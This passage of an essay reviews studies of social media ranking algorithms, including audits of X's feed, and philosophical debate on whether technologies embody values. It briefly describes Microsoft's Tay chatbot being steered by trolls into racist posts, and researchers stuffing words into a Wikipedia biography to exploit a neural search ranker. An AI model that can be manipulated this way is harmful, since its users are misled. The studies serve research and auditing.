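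The last row of the table compares what people do with what they say they want. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But users in this study said they liked the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more overall, and its political tweets less. So engagement was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preferences, in an analysis they hadn't preregistered. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the user wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. The resulting lists were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's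 lists. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore show people more views they already agree with.

It is unclear whether that would happen on a whole platform. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. The result also depended on the scoring rule. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and the lists didn't become more one-sided.

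The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Since the study, X has replaced the ranking model and changed the weights in its scoring rule, so these effects may be larger or smaller now.

### Test accounts after an election

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern using a different method in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The language model GPT-4o operated each account from a description of one of 14 invented people, based on census and polling data. It decided whether that person would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account had four sessions a day on the ranked feed and four on the chronological one.

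For each type of post, the researchers compared its share of the two feeds:

$$\text{amplification} = \left(\frac{\text{share of ranked feed}}{\text{share of chronological feed}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the chronological feed and about 5.4 percent of the ranked feed, an amplification of 39 percent.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
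|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* Small enough to be chance.

Left-leaning accounts received extra right-leaning posts, even though simply matching users' politics should have given them extra left-leaning ones. The ranked feed also brings in posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the lean may come partly from which posts X gathers and partly from how it orders them. All the accounts were new, and their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five, so X may treat established users differently.

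Morosini and colleagues also changed each account's apparent age, gender or location while keeping the invented person behind it the same. Averaged over all 14 people, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. For individual people, 26 of 252 results passed the usual threshold for significance, while about 13 would be expected by chance. The effects went in different directions for different people, so an audit that reports only averages could miss them. The researchers treat this part as exploratory because each combination had only 20 accounts.

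The audit can't show whether the extra posts would have changed anyone's opinions, because no people were reading them.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

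Before the study, 76 percent of the participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The study therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

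| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Their sizes are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump investigations. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

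Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people identified with, or in how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. Seven weeks may be too short to change such settled attitudes, whereas opinions on a current investigation or a war are easier to shift. But experiments in which researchers deliberately reordered feeds have affected hostility between parties over short periods.

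The second column is harder to explain. If the algorithm moves people to the right, we might expect removing it to move them back. The group that had it removed was three times as large, so a 5.5-point reversal would have been easy to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues' main explanation is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it contained more conservative posts (17.1 percent against 14.6), more posts from political activists (27.3 against 21.5) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3 against 26.7). People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would remain in their feeds even if they switched back. When the researchers checked chronological feeds at the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to the ranked feed than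 for those who had never left the chronological one.

If this is right, the chronological feed isn't a clean benchmark for measuring the algorithm's influence, because some of the accounts in it are there because of earlier recommendations. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own design. So comparing the two feeds at one moment could understate the algorithm's effect over several years.

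Another possible explanation is that users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did may differ from other users. They were somewhat older and more likely to be white and to have been to college. Adjusting for such characteristics changed the results little, but nobody measured traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

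### The Meta experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

The Meta and X results are consistent. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no detectable political effect either. Nobody tested what happened when Facebook users who had avoided the ranked feed began to use it. So the Meta result shows that removing the ranked feed for a few months didn't undo whatever influence it had, but it doesn't show that the feed had never influenced its users.

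Studies in which people left Facebook give this explanation some support, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. In a 2018 experiment, leaving reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 experiment, it reduced reported net votes for Trump, although that effect missed the preregistered threshold for significance.

The platforms also differ. X is unusually political, and its algorithm promoted conservative posts to Democrats as well as to Republicans and independents. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push some users left and others right, with little change on average. The direction of the switch still seems the better explanation, because it accounts for two different results on one platform in the same summer. But it depends partly on the claim about followed accounts, which has more direct support on X than on Facebook.

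Neither experiment could measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also affects what people write. If only a few thousand users switch to a chronological feed, everyone they follow still has a reason to write posts that do well in the ranked feed.

### How active users shape everyone's list

A ranking can favour extreme content even if its formula doesn't mention politics. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied one way this can happen, using a model and two experiments. In their system, a click on a news item increases its popularity by

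$$1 + \eta h$$

where *h* is 1 if the reader also likes or shares the item and 0 otherwise, and η is the reward for doing so. Popular items move up the list. A second setting, λ, controls personalisation. At λ = 0 everyone's clicks count equally towards a single list. At λ = 1 left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers have separate lists, each based only on their own group's clicks.

In the first experiment, 432 people chose from lists of ten randomly ordered articles. They preferred articles that matched their politics, and were somewhat more likely to click articles near the top of the list. About half of the people with the most extreme views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 percent of the others.

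That difference gives extreme readers more influence. Suppose one reader likes or shares 50 percent of the articles they click, and a second reader likes or shares 35 percent. With η = 0, each click adds 1. With η = 100, the first reader's clicks add 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 on average and the second reader's add 36. If both click equally often, the first reader has about 40 percent more influence on the order.

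The second experiment had 1,534 participants and lists that changed as people used them. Half of the lists had no reward or personalisation, and the other half had a large reward (η = 100) and full personalisation. In the lists without personalisation, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4. In the personalised lists for right-leaning readers, centrist articles averaged 5.5 and far-right articles averaged 3.2. Clicks on the most extreme articles from a reader's own side rose by about 20 percent among both left-leaning and right-leaning readers.

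Because both settings changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations suggest that personalisation did more to drive the two sides apart. The effects also varied by topic, and on gender policy the gap between what left- and right-leaning participants clicked didn't grow. The website was artificial, labelled every headline as left, right or centre, and required people to choose exactly one. The experiment measured clicks, and someone who clicks on an extreme article doesn't necessarily come to agree with it.

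D'Ignazi and colleagues compare their settings to Facebook's 2018 change, which gave more weight to comments and reshares. The comparison is reasonable in direction, but Facebook's score had many more terms, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would carry over to Facebook.

### Do recommendations match people's values?

If behaviour at least partly reflects people's values, a recommender trained on behaviour might match those values without any information about them. Doting tested this in *On the Same Page?* (2026), a master's thesis at Delft, with data from Goodreads, a site where readers review books. Doting used a dictionary that links over a thousand English words to ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Doting ranked each user's values by counting these words in the user's reviews, and ranked the values in the recommended books by counting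 them in the book descriptions.

Doting compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Four standard recommenders averaged 0.24, with scores from 0.13 to 0.29. Ten values form 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, a τ of 0.24 means that the user's order and the books' order match on about 28 pairs and differ on 17. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match on 22 or 23 pairs on average.

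The recommendations matched users' values slightly. Some of the agreement may come from words that are common in all writing about books, which could produce a positive score even for books picked at random. Word counts are also a crude measure of values, because a reader who complains that a thriller glorifies power still uses a word associated with power.

Giving four recommenders each user's value profile raised the match for three of them. For the simplest, which looks for users with similar tastes, the match rose from 0.27 to 0.33, but its accuracy in predicting which books people would later like fell by 46 percent. One apparent gain of 31 percent shrank to 5 percent when Doting trained both versions for the same length of time. These tests used old records, so they don't show whether readers would have been happier with the new lists.

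### What users notice

Users can also audit these systems themselves. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops in which 21 people examined a search system the researchers had built on Wikipedia articles. They first searched for "famous doctor" with a ranker that matches keywords, which gave poor results. They then tried a neural ranker, which returned mostly biographies of doctors. Its ordering got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance, but the participants noticed that most of the doctors were men and many were European, which the score didn't measure.

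In the final task, the participants searched for "Tylenol", a painkiller, with the neural ranker. The researchers had tampered with one biography by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. This exploited a weakness in the ranker and lifted the biography from 17th place into the top five. At first the participants accepted the results, and one called them "quite relevant". They became suspicious only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

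Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in the ranker during the earlier tasks. That is plausible, but no comparison group saw the altered list first, so tiredness or a lack of interest in painkillers may also have contributed. Either way, participants missed a fairly crude manipulation in a list of five results, even though the session was about finding faults. Audits that rely on users' reports are probably better at finding visible problems, such as a page full of men, than tampering in results that look sensible.

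### Evidence about intentions

None of these results shows that anyone intended the effects. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, found that X leans towards conservative posts, but they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. Musk may have chosen to keep or strengthen that lean. D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment shows how users' habits can produce a skew that no designer intended, although the mechanism in their experiment favoured both extremes. It would explain a lean to one side only if that side were more active or more numerous.

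A system's code can sometimes narrow down the possibilities. Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines in X's original public repository, which the company last updated in September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. In 13 cases, they reached something X had not released, such as a trained model, a list or a setting.

Bekavac and Mayer also traced a label that Grok, X's language model, can attach to posts to mark them as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement, and they found nothing in the release that uses it to rank or remove posts. However, the code can record how many posts with each label a particular user sees, and the release doesn't show whether any other service uses those records.

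The 2023 multiplier for paid verification was the clearest sign of intention, because an engineer must have written it deliberately. It was 4 for viewers who followed the author and 2 for everyone else. By 2025 these multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still received an author's verification status as an input. The model may have learned to favour paying authors, disfavour them or ignore their status, and the code doesn't show which.

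Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to missing settings in parts of the repository that the current feed never uses, so a less careful reader could have accused X of practices it had already dropped. Their audit doesn't cover the rewritten system that X published in January 2026, or the weights it released that August.

Even complete code wouldn't record why somebody chose a multiplier of 4. Investigators need evidence such as Crandall's testimony or Facebook's leaked documents to learn the reason.

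## Can a technology hold values at all?

Crandall's testimony showed what American Airlines wanted from its flight display, but not whether the display itself held that value or only the people at American did. Some philosophers think all talk of embedded values is a mistake, because only people can hold values.

### The neutrality thesis

The neutrality thesis is the claim that technologies hold no moral values and that only people and their uses do. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), gives the example of a knife, which can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one. On the neutral view, the peeling is good and the killing is bad, but the knife is neither. Miller notes that philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis, although it remains common among the public and developers. The mathematician Hannah Fry has applied the thesis to algorithms, pointing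 out that GPS, which the military invented to launch nuclear missiles, now helps deliver pizzas.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, turns this rather loose idea into something one could refute. The word "technology" can refer to whole systems that include people, but the debate is mostly about artefacts, the objects people make for a purpose. Defenders also tend to say that artefacts *cannot* hold values, which is stronger than saying that they happen not to. The strong form of the thesis is therefore:

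> Necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values.

A single possible artefact that holds a moral value would refute the claim that no artefact can hold one, so critics don't have to show that every artefact does. Heyndels also mentions a weaker form of the claim, in which artefacts do hold values but always conflicting ones that cancel out. It is unclear how anyone would add up the values to check this.

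Many objections to neutrality show only that technology influences what people value. *On Guns and other Devices*, for example, observes that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. The philosopher David Morrow, in an argument discussed by the technology-ethics institute IEET, holds that technologies aren't always neutral because they change what people must give up to take each option. *Designing for Values* rightly treats the shaping of human will and the presence of built-in values as separate grounds for rejecting neutrality. A long drought also changes what people care about and what they must give up to wash a car, but nobody thinks the drought holds values. A defender of the strong thesis could likewise accept that a feed full of arguments might lead its users to prize winning them.

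### Winner's bridges

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some artefacts are political in themselves. Winner described about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly had them built low to keep buses off the parkways. This would have made it harder for poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, to reach the beaches. If the story is true, the bridges kept excluding them long after Moses had lost power. Winner thought other technologies, such as nuclear power, require particular political arrangements to work at all.

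The story came from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) found that it rested on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Koppelman had noticed the low bridges while driving, measured one at eleven feet, and inferred Moses's purpose from the height. He spoke to Caro almost half a century after the events.

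Joerges also pointed out that American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks, with one apparent exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have let buses in. People without cars could reach Long Island by railway, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, though Moses did veto a branch line to Jones Beach. The sociologist Bruno Latour accepted that Moses meant to keep trucks out but, in *Bruno Latour* (Domus, 2022), dismissed the charge about buses full of black passengers as ideology. He thought it was always hard to infer a designer's intention from the design.

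Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, reexamined the bridge measurements in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, he found that Moses had copied the low bridges from earlier parkways in Westchester County, and that the ban on commercial traffic was about scenery and had nothing to do with race. But he also compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that the clearances on Moses's parkway were substantially lower.

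The ban on buses weakens the story but doesn't refute it. Moses didn't need low bridges to keep buses out in the 1920s, but he could have wanted them because a later official could lift a ban much more easily than rebuild the bridges. The unusually low clearances are consistent with that motive, but also with a wish to save money.

The philosophical argument doesn't depend on whether the story about Moses is true. Heyndels points out that the strong thesis concerns every possible artefact, so an imaginary official with imaginary bridges would be as good a counterexample. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, likewise suggest treating the bridges as a thought experiment. Proving the story true wouldn't settle the matter either, because a defender of neutrality could accept everything Caro wrote and still attribute the racism to Moses rather than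 to the bridges.

### Pitt's demand to be shown the value

The philosopher Joseph Pitt takes this line in a 2014 article that is the main explicit defence of neutrality. Following Miller and Heyndels, we can set out the argument in three steps:

1. An artefact can hold moral values only if people can identify those values empirically in the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify moral values empirically in an artefact.
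3. Therefore, artefacts hold no moral values.

Pitt supports the second step by imagining a blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses and asking someone to point to the value. If they point to the number for the height, Pitt sees only a distance. The blueprint has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in the drawing marks any of them as a human value. Pitt also finds no values in the finished bridge, which consists of bricks, stones and pavement, and asks of the supposed values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

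We can ask the same about a feed that scores replies highly. Its settings might include one line that gives a predicted reply a weight of 10 and another that gives a server 10 seconds to respond. Nothing in either line makes it moral. As the example of posts A and B showed, we also can't tell from the number why the operator chose it.

Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would hold. A university football stadium may mean prestige to the president, a step towards a professional career to the players, and everything good about the university to the students. Similarly, a feed's operator, its advertisers and its users may want different things from a reply.

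Pitt's argument depends largely on his definition of a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group that motivates action. Endorsing is an act or attitude, and bridges can't act or hold attitudes. On this definition, the reply weight may result from an endorsement but can't be one. Pitt (2004) had already argued in *Ethical Colonialism* for placing the normative element in the people who make decisions about technologies, partly because this would make a creative democracy easier to attain.

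Pitt also argues that even if we can say that a technology holds values, the claim is trivial. Drawing on Rudner's argument about inductive risk, Pitt accepts that engineers' decisions involve values, so one could say that a concrete ceiling holds the engineers' view of how to balance cost against safety. But Pitt thinks this tells us only that people make decisions and that their decisions involve values.

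### Miller's objections

Miller disputes both premises. Against the first, Miller argues that a value can be present even if someone can't recognize it. A blind person may value excellence in archery, and collect mementos of great archers, without being able to recognize a good archer. Designs can even work because people overlook the values in them. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, but many passers-by never notice that function.

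Miller also thinks the definition of value comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it seems to rule out values in material objects from the start. Miller prefers to define a value as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, by how much people care about them or how things ought to be. This definition leaves open what can hold values.

Against the second premise, Miller gives cases in which people identify values in designs. The design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. A road sign that warns of danger promotes safety through its shape and reflective surface as well as its words. Miller proposes that an artefact holds a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features.

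The reply weight probably fails this test. A high weight would help an operator who wants to promote conversation, but there are other reasonable justifications for it, such as the rarity of replies or the revenue they may bring in. Failing the test doesn't show that the feed is neutral, because Miller offers only a sufficient condition. But Moses's bridges also fail the test if engineers can justify their height by cost or scenery.

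Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts make values last. American attitudes to race changed a great deal after the 1920s, while the bridges stayed as they were. New York could have built its subway for people with disabilities from the start, but adapting it now would mean digging much of it up. This argument works less well for a reply weight, which an operator can easily change. The weight's effects may still last after it is changed, though, if people keep following accounts they found through the feed, as Gauthier and colleagues' participants did.

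Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong, but thinks these objections fail. The blind archery enthusiast might recognize a good archer from how the archer talks or how long each shot takes, since "empirical" doesn't mean "visual". In any case, Pitt needs only to say that someone with suitable skills could identify the value. In Heyndels's example, a person who can't program couldn't tell from Twitter's code whether it artificially boosts its owner's posts, but that doesn't make the fact unidentifiable. So a value that most people overlook isn't a counterexample to the first premise. Heyndels agrees that the definition begs the question, but points out that this is a problem for the second premise, not the first.

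On the road sign, Heyndels says Pitt can agree that a warning needs paint and metal, but still hold that these materials are neutral with respect to safety and that the message exists only because people interpret them. Heyndels seems right about the archer, but a little too dismissive of the sign example. Miller argues that we can't neatly separate a sign from its purpose, and Heyndels's own reply to Pitt begins with a similar thought.

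### From functions to values

Heyndels replies that artefacts are more than physical objects. A physicist can give a hammer's mass and shape, but we have to know what the hammer is for to say that it is broken. Engineers routinely describe artefacts by their functions, and a description that leaves functions out misses part of what makes something an artefact.

People can discover a thing's function through ordinary research. Biologists worked out that the heart pumps blood, and historians can look for evidence of why somebody built a bridge. Joerges and Caro, for example, disagree about what Moses's bridges were for, but both treat it as a question that evidence could answer.

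Heyndels argues that researchers can identify the values an artefact serves once they know its function. People built the sea dikes in the Netherlands to protect themselves from floods, and mainly use them for that, so the dikes hold the value of safety. Later use also matters, so the value an artefact holds could change if people built it for a bad end but then used it mostly for a good one. Heyndels also allows for values that come from harmful functions nobody intended, which raises further problems about designers' intentions.

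Heyndels's account gives a more definite answer about the feed than Miller's test does. The reply weight's function is to raise posts that are likely to get replies, and an engineer can confirm this by changing the weight and watching the order. Identifying the larger purpose takes other evidence, such as Facebook's announcement that it wanted more meaningful exchanges between friends and relatives. If an operator chose the weight for that reason, and the feed mostly does bring friends together, the feed holds the value of friendship in Heyndels's sense. If most of the replies are quarrels between strangers, the operator's purpose still supports that conclusion, but the feed's actual use does not.

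The step from functions to values is the easiest to challenge. Measurements can show that a dike keeps the water out, but not that keeping people safe is good. Pitt could accept the whole account of functions and still insist that the moral part lies in our judgement of them. The best answer is probably that we can identify a value without proving that it is worth having. An anthropologist can find out that a community values loyalty without deciding whether it should.

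Heyndels also rejects Pitt's definition, arguing that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, and not their act of endorsing it. Much of the dispute depends on which definition is used. The neutrality thesis is true almost by definition if values are endorsements, and the feed does not count against it. But if values are the ends that people endorse, a technology can be designed to serve one end rather than another, and the strong thesis looks false.

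### The trouble with "embedding"

Some scholars of science and technology object to the word "embedding" because it suggests that a value is a finished thing that somebody can put into an object. But people keep reinterpreting their values, partly in response to new technologies. For example, respect for persons had little to do with medicine until the 1970s, when people came to think that it required doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Scholars call this two-way shaping of technology and society *co-production*. On this view, people attribute values to a whole system of software, users and institutions, and looking for those values in the code is misleading.

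Microsoft's chatbot Tay supports this view. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and after a coordinated effort by internet trolls it began to publish racist messages, so Microsoft shut it down within a day. Reading the original program would have revealed no racism. In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied a case closer to ranking, an advertisement for science and engineering jobs. Its wording was gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it, apparently because other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. The gap came from the auction software together with the advertisers' budgets and their ideas about who buys things.

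The feed shows how a measurement's meaning can change. At first, a reply may be a fairly good sign of interest. Once authors learn that replies bring exposure, some will write posts designed to provoke them, and readers will reply more often just to complain. The weight is still 10, but it now favours posts that provoke people as well as posts that interest them. X introduced its label for posts that fish for replies in response to behaviour that its own feed had encouraged.

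Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, compare feeds with Winner's bridges. A bridge can discriminate consistently because it stays the same, and its permanence also gives people a common object to argue about. They draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who compared the things people share to a table that both connects and separates those who sit around it. A social media algorithm keeps adjusting to its users, so what lies between them keeps changing. They conclude that algorithms have politics in a different way from bridges.

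They also accept that platforms have stable parts, such as moderation policies. A reply weight is another stable part, because it applies to all users until somebody changes it. This makes it more like the bridge than like the predictions it multiplies.

The co-production objection is useful for engineers who hope to fix every bias by rewriting code. But it gives little support to the claim that technology is neutral, because it implies that we can't separate a neutral tool from the people who give it a purpose. It can also obscure the designer's role. The meaning of a reply may depend on thousands of people, but if the operator cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 1, post A moves above post B that same day.

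### When the software selects the posts

Swoboda and Lauwaert think it matters that bridges and stadiums don't choose between options. They first argue that Pitt takes the word "in" too literally, since hardly anyone believes values are physically inside things. On their reading, a technology holds a value if its design alone gives us good reason to expect that the results of using it will fit that value.

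They then use Pitt's own account to argue against neutrality. For Pitt, values are what people use to rank options and choose between them. A bridge does neither, so Pitt can plausibly deny that it has values. But some AI systems rank options and select the best one. If ranking and choosing involve values, it is harder to deny that such systems can have them.

Swoboda and Lauwaert's evidence comes from software agents that play text adventure games. One agent had an added model, an "artificial conscience", that estimated how immoral each possible action was and made the agent less likely to choose the worst ones. On a benchmark of 134 games, it behaved better than the same kind of agent without the conscience in ten of thirteen categories, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. These results show that designers can make an agent's choices fit moral values more closely, which is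 enough for values to be "in" a technology as Swoboda and Lauwaert use the word. Pitt would still ask why fitting a value amounts to having one.

Their argument applies only partly to a feed. They follow the philosopher James Moor in denying that a cash machine holds the value of honesty just because it displays the right balance, since it has no internal representation of anything moral. A feed with a high reply weight is more like the cash machine than the agent with a conscience. Although it ranks options, it does so by predicted behaviour, and nothing in it represents conversation as good. We can still expect its design to favour posts that get replies, so it may pass the looser test if replies are a reliable sign of something people value.

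A defender of neutrality can still argue that a feed selects posts without preferring them, just as a sieve selects small stones from gravel. They can add that the company chose the weight, and another company could use the same software with a weight of −10 to bury arguments. Miller attributes to Winner a useful distinction between a type of technology and a particular example of it. Weighted scoring as a type looks fairly neutral between ends, but that is a poor defence of a running feed in which somebody has set the reply weight to 10.

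A feed puts post B above post A before the reader does anything, so the defender can't say that everything depends on how the reader uses it, the way a hammer's effects depend on whether someone hits a nail or a person. The defender might answer that the real user is the operator, who uses the feed to promote replies. The operator does use it that way, but never compared A with B, and perhaps nobody at the company has seen either post. The operator chose a rule and the software applied it, so we need to mention both to explain why B came first.

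Even if the software endorses nothing, it doesn't follow that its ranking favours nothing. Pitt's argument supports at most the first claim, and the second is false of this feed however we define a value. A company that calls its feed "just a tool" may be relying on listeners to confuse the two claims.

Miller thinks the dispute has practical consequences, and cites Albert Speer, Nazi Germany's armaments minister, who admitted to exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. Miller argues that if death-camp furnaces hold evil values, engineers should refuse to build them even in an extreme emergency, whereas if the furnaces are neutral, engineers would have to weigh the possible good uses against the bad. Choosing a reply weight rarely calls for such an absolute verdict. Whether Pitt or Heyndels is right, an engineer deciding between a weight of 1 and a weight of 10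 has to find out what kinds of replies people will write.

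## Can a system hold values that nobody intended?

Suppose the engineer chooses a reply weight of 10 because the company wants people to talk to each other, but doesn't find out what kinds of replies they will write. Post A from the earlier example is a friend's holiday photograph, and post B insults the supporters of a football club. B attracts fewer likes but three times as many replies, so it scores 0.34 and A scores 0.20. The same thing happens all over the site, and within a few months hostile posts make up 25 percent of the posts the feed shows, compared with 10 percent of those it could show. Nobody at the company wanted this, or noticed it until outsiders audited the feed.

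The feed plainly favours hostile posts, but it is less clear whether it holds hostility as a value (or a *disvalue*, the philosophers' word for a bad one). If it does, hostility is an implicit value in the fullest sense, because nobody had it in mind. Pitt would answer that artefacts hold no values at all. Philosophers who reject that answer disagree about whether an artefact can hold a value that nobody intended.

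### Designing for a value

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two philosophers of technology, think a system can't hold values that nobody intended. According to the definition they published in 2014, an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can achieve or contribute to that value, and can do so because people designed the artefact for it. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to keep floods out and it does so. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. Tollon (2021) explains in *Artifacts and affordances* that the knife doesn't embody health either, because its function is only to cut, even if cutting bread may help somebody stay healthy. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because it doesn't contribute to the patient's well-being even though its makers intended it to.

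What the feed embodies therefore depends on what the company wanted. If the company wanted lively discussion of any kind, it designed the feed for that and got it, so the feed embodies lively discussion. If it wanted friendly conversation, the feed is more like the pacemaker. Either way, the feed doesn't embody hostility.

Van de Poel and Kroes also separated intended, realised and embodied values, a distinction that van de Poel applied to AI systems in 2020. Intended values are those designers aim at, and realised values are those that result from use. An embodied value is both intended by the designers and realised when people use the design properly. It requires both because a design can fail to achieve what was intended, and results can depend on accident or misuse. For instance, one crash in freak weather doesn't show that a self-driving car has an unsafe design.

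A value belongs to an artefact only if the reasons for valuing it come from the artefact itself. If Ana promises to give Ben a vase, she has a reason to look after it, but that reason comes from her promise and would be just as strong if the vase were ugly. Van de Poel thinks that neither good intentions nor a lucky result guarantees that the reasons come from the artefact. In his terms, hostility is a realised value of the feed but not an embodied one.

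This verdict treats the feed like the bread knife, but the comparison is weak. The feed promotes insults while everyone uses it just as the company expected, whereas a knife kills when somebody uses it for a purpose its makers didn't intend. Van de Poel sees the difficulty. His example is a recommender that its designers built to serve customers but that systematically helps to create filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already share. He grants that it may seem mistaken to deny that such a system embodies anything bad. But without the requirement of intention, bread knives would embody killing, and most artefacts would embody far too many values. He concludes that once a system regularly does harm, its designers are obliged to redesign it, and that until they do, it fails to embody a good value such as respect.

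That description seems too mild. A feed in random order would also fail to embody respect, but only about 10 percent of its posts would be hostile, compared with 25 percent in the company's feed. Van de Poel can say that the company's feed realises more hostility, but not that anything about the feed itself is worse.

What the managers do after they read the audit also matters. Van de Poel allows an unintended effect to become an embodied value if people later redesign the artefact, or adopt a new plan for using it, with that effect in mind. If the managers keep the weight at 10 because quarrels bring people back to the site, they now intend the quarrels, so the feed plausibly embodies them. If they keep it reluctantly, because they know no other way to get friends talking, they foresee the quarrels without aiming at them, even though the code and the posts would be the same as in the first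 case.

### What a learning system can lose

A dike stays much as its builders left it, but software that learns can stop serving a value that its designers gave it. Van de Poel calls this *disembodying* a value. Suppose the company retrains its feed every night on the previous day's behaviour. At launch, the model gives a typical insult a 0.04 chance of a like and only a 0.01 chance of a reply, so the insult scores 0.14 and ranks below the photograph. Then people begin to answer insults. The model's estimate of the chance of a reply, *p*, rises a little each night until the two posts tie:

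$$0.04 + 10p = 0.10 + 10 \times 0.01$$

This gives *p* = 0.016. Once the estimate passes 1.6 percent, insults rank above holiday photographs, even though no engineer has changed the code and the weight is still 10.

If the feed embodied friendly conversation at launch, it has lost that value because it no longer serves it. But it hasn't gained hostility, since nobody designed it for that. On this account, a system can lose a value without anyone deciding anything, but can gain one only if somebody intends it. Van de Poel warns that software which learns its values from its surroundings may pick up bad ones, but his definition doesn't count those as embodied.

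Van de Poel also applies the account to whole systems, including the people who work in them and the rules they follow. For a system to embody civility, only some of its parts need to have civility as their purpose. If the company bans insults and employs moderators who remove most of them, the site could embody civility even though the reply weight works against it. A conclusion about the ranking therefore needn't apply to the whole site.

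Users' habits are part of such a system too. *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance* (Steinert, 2024) gives the example of the Tokyo subway, where passengers' customs for boarding quickly at rush hour help the trains run on time. In the test case, the feed stayed friendly at first partly because people ignored insults, and it changed when they lost that habit.

### Klenk's objections

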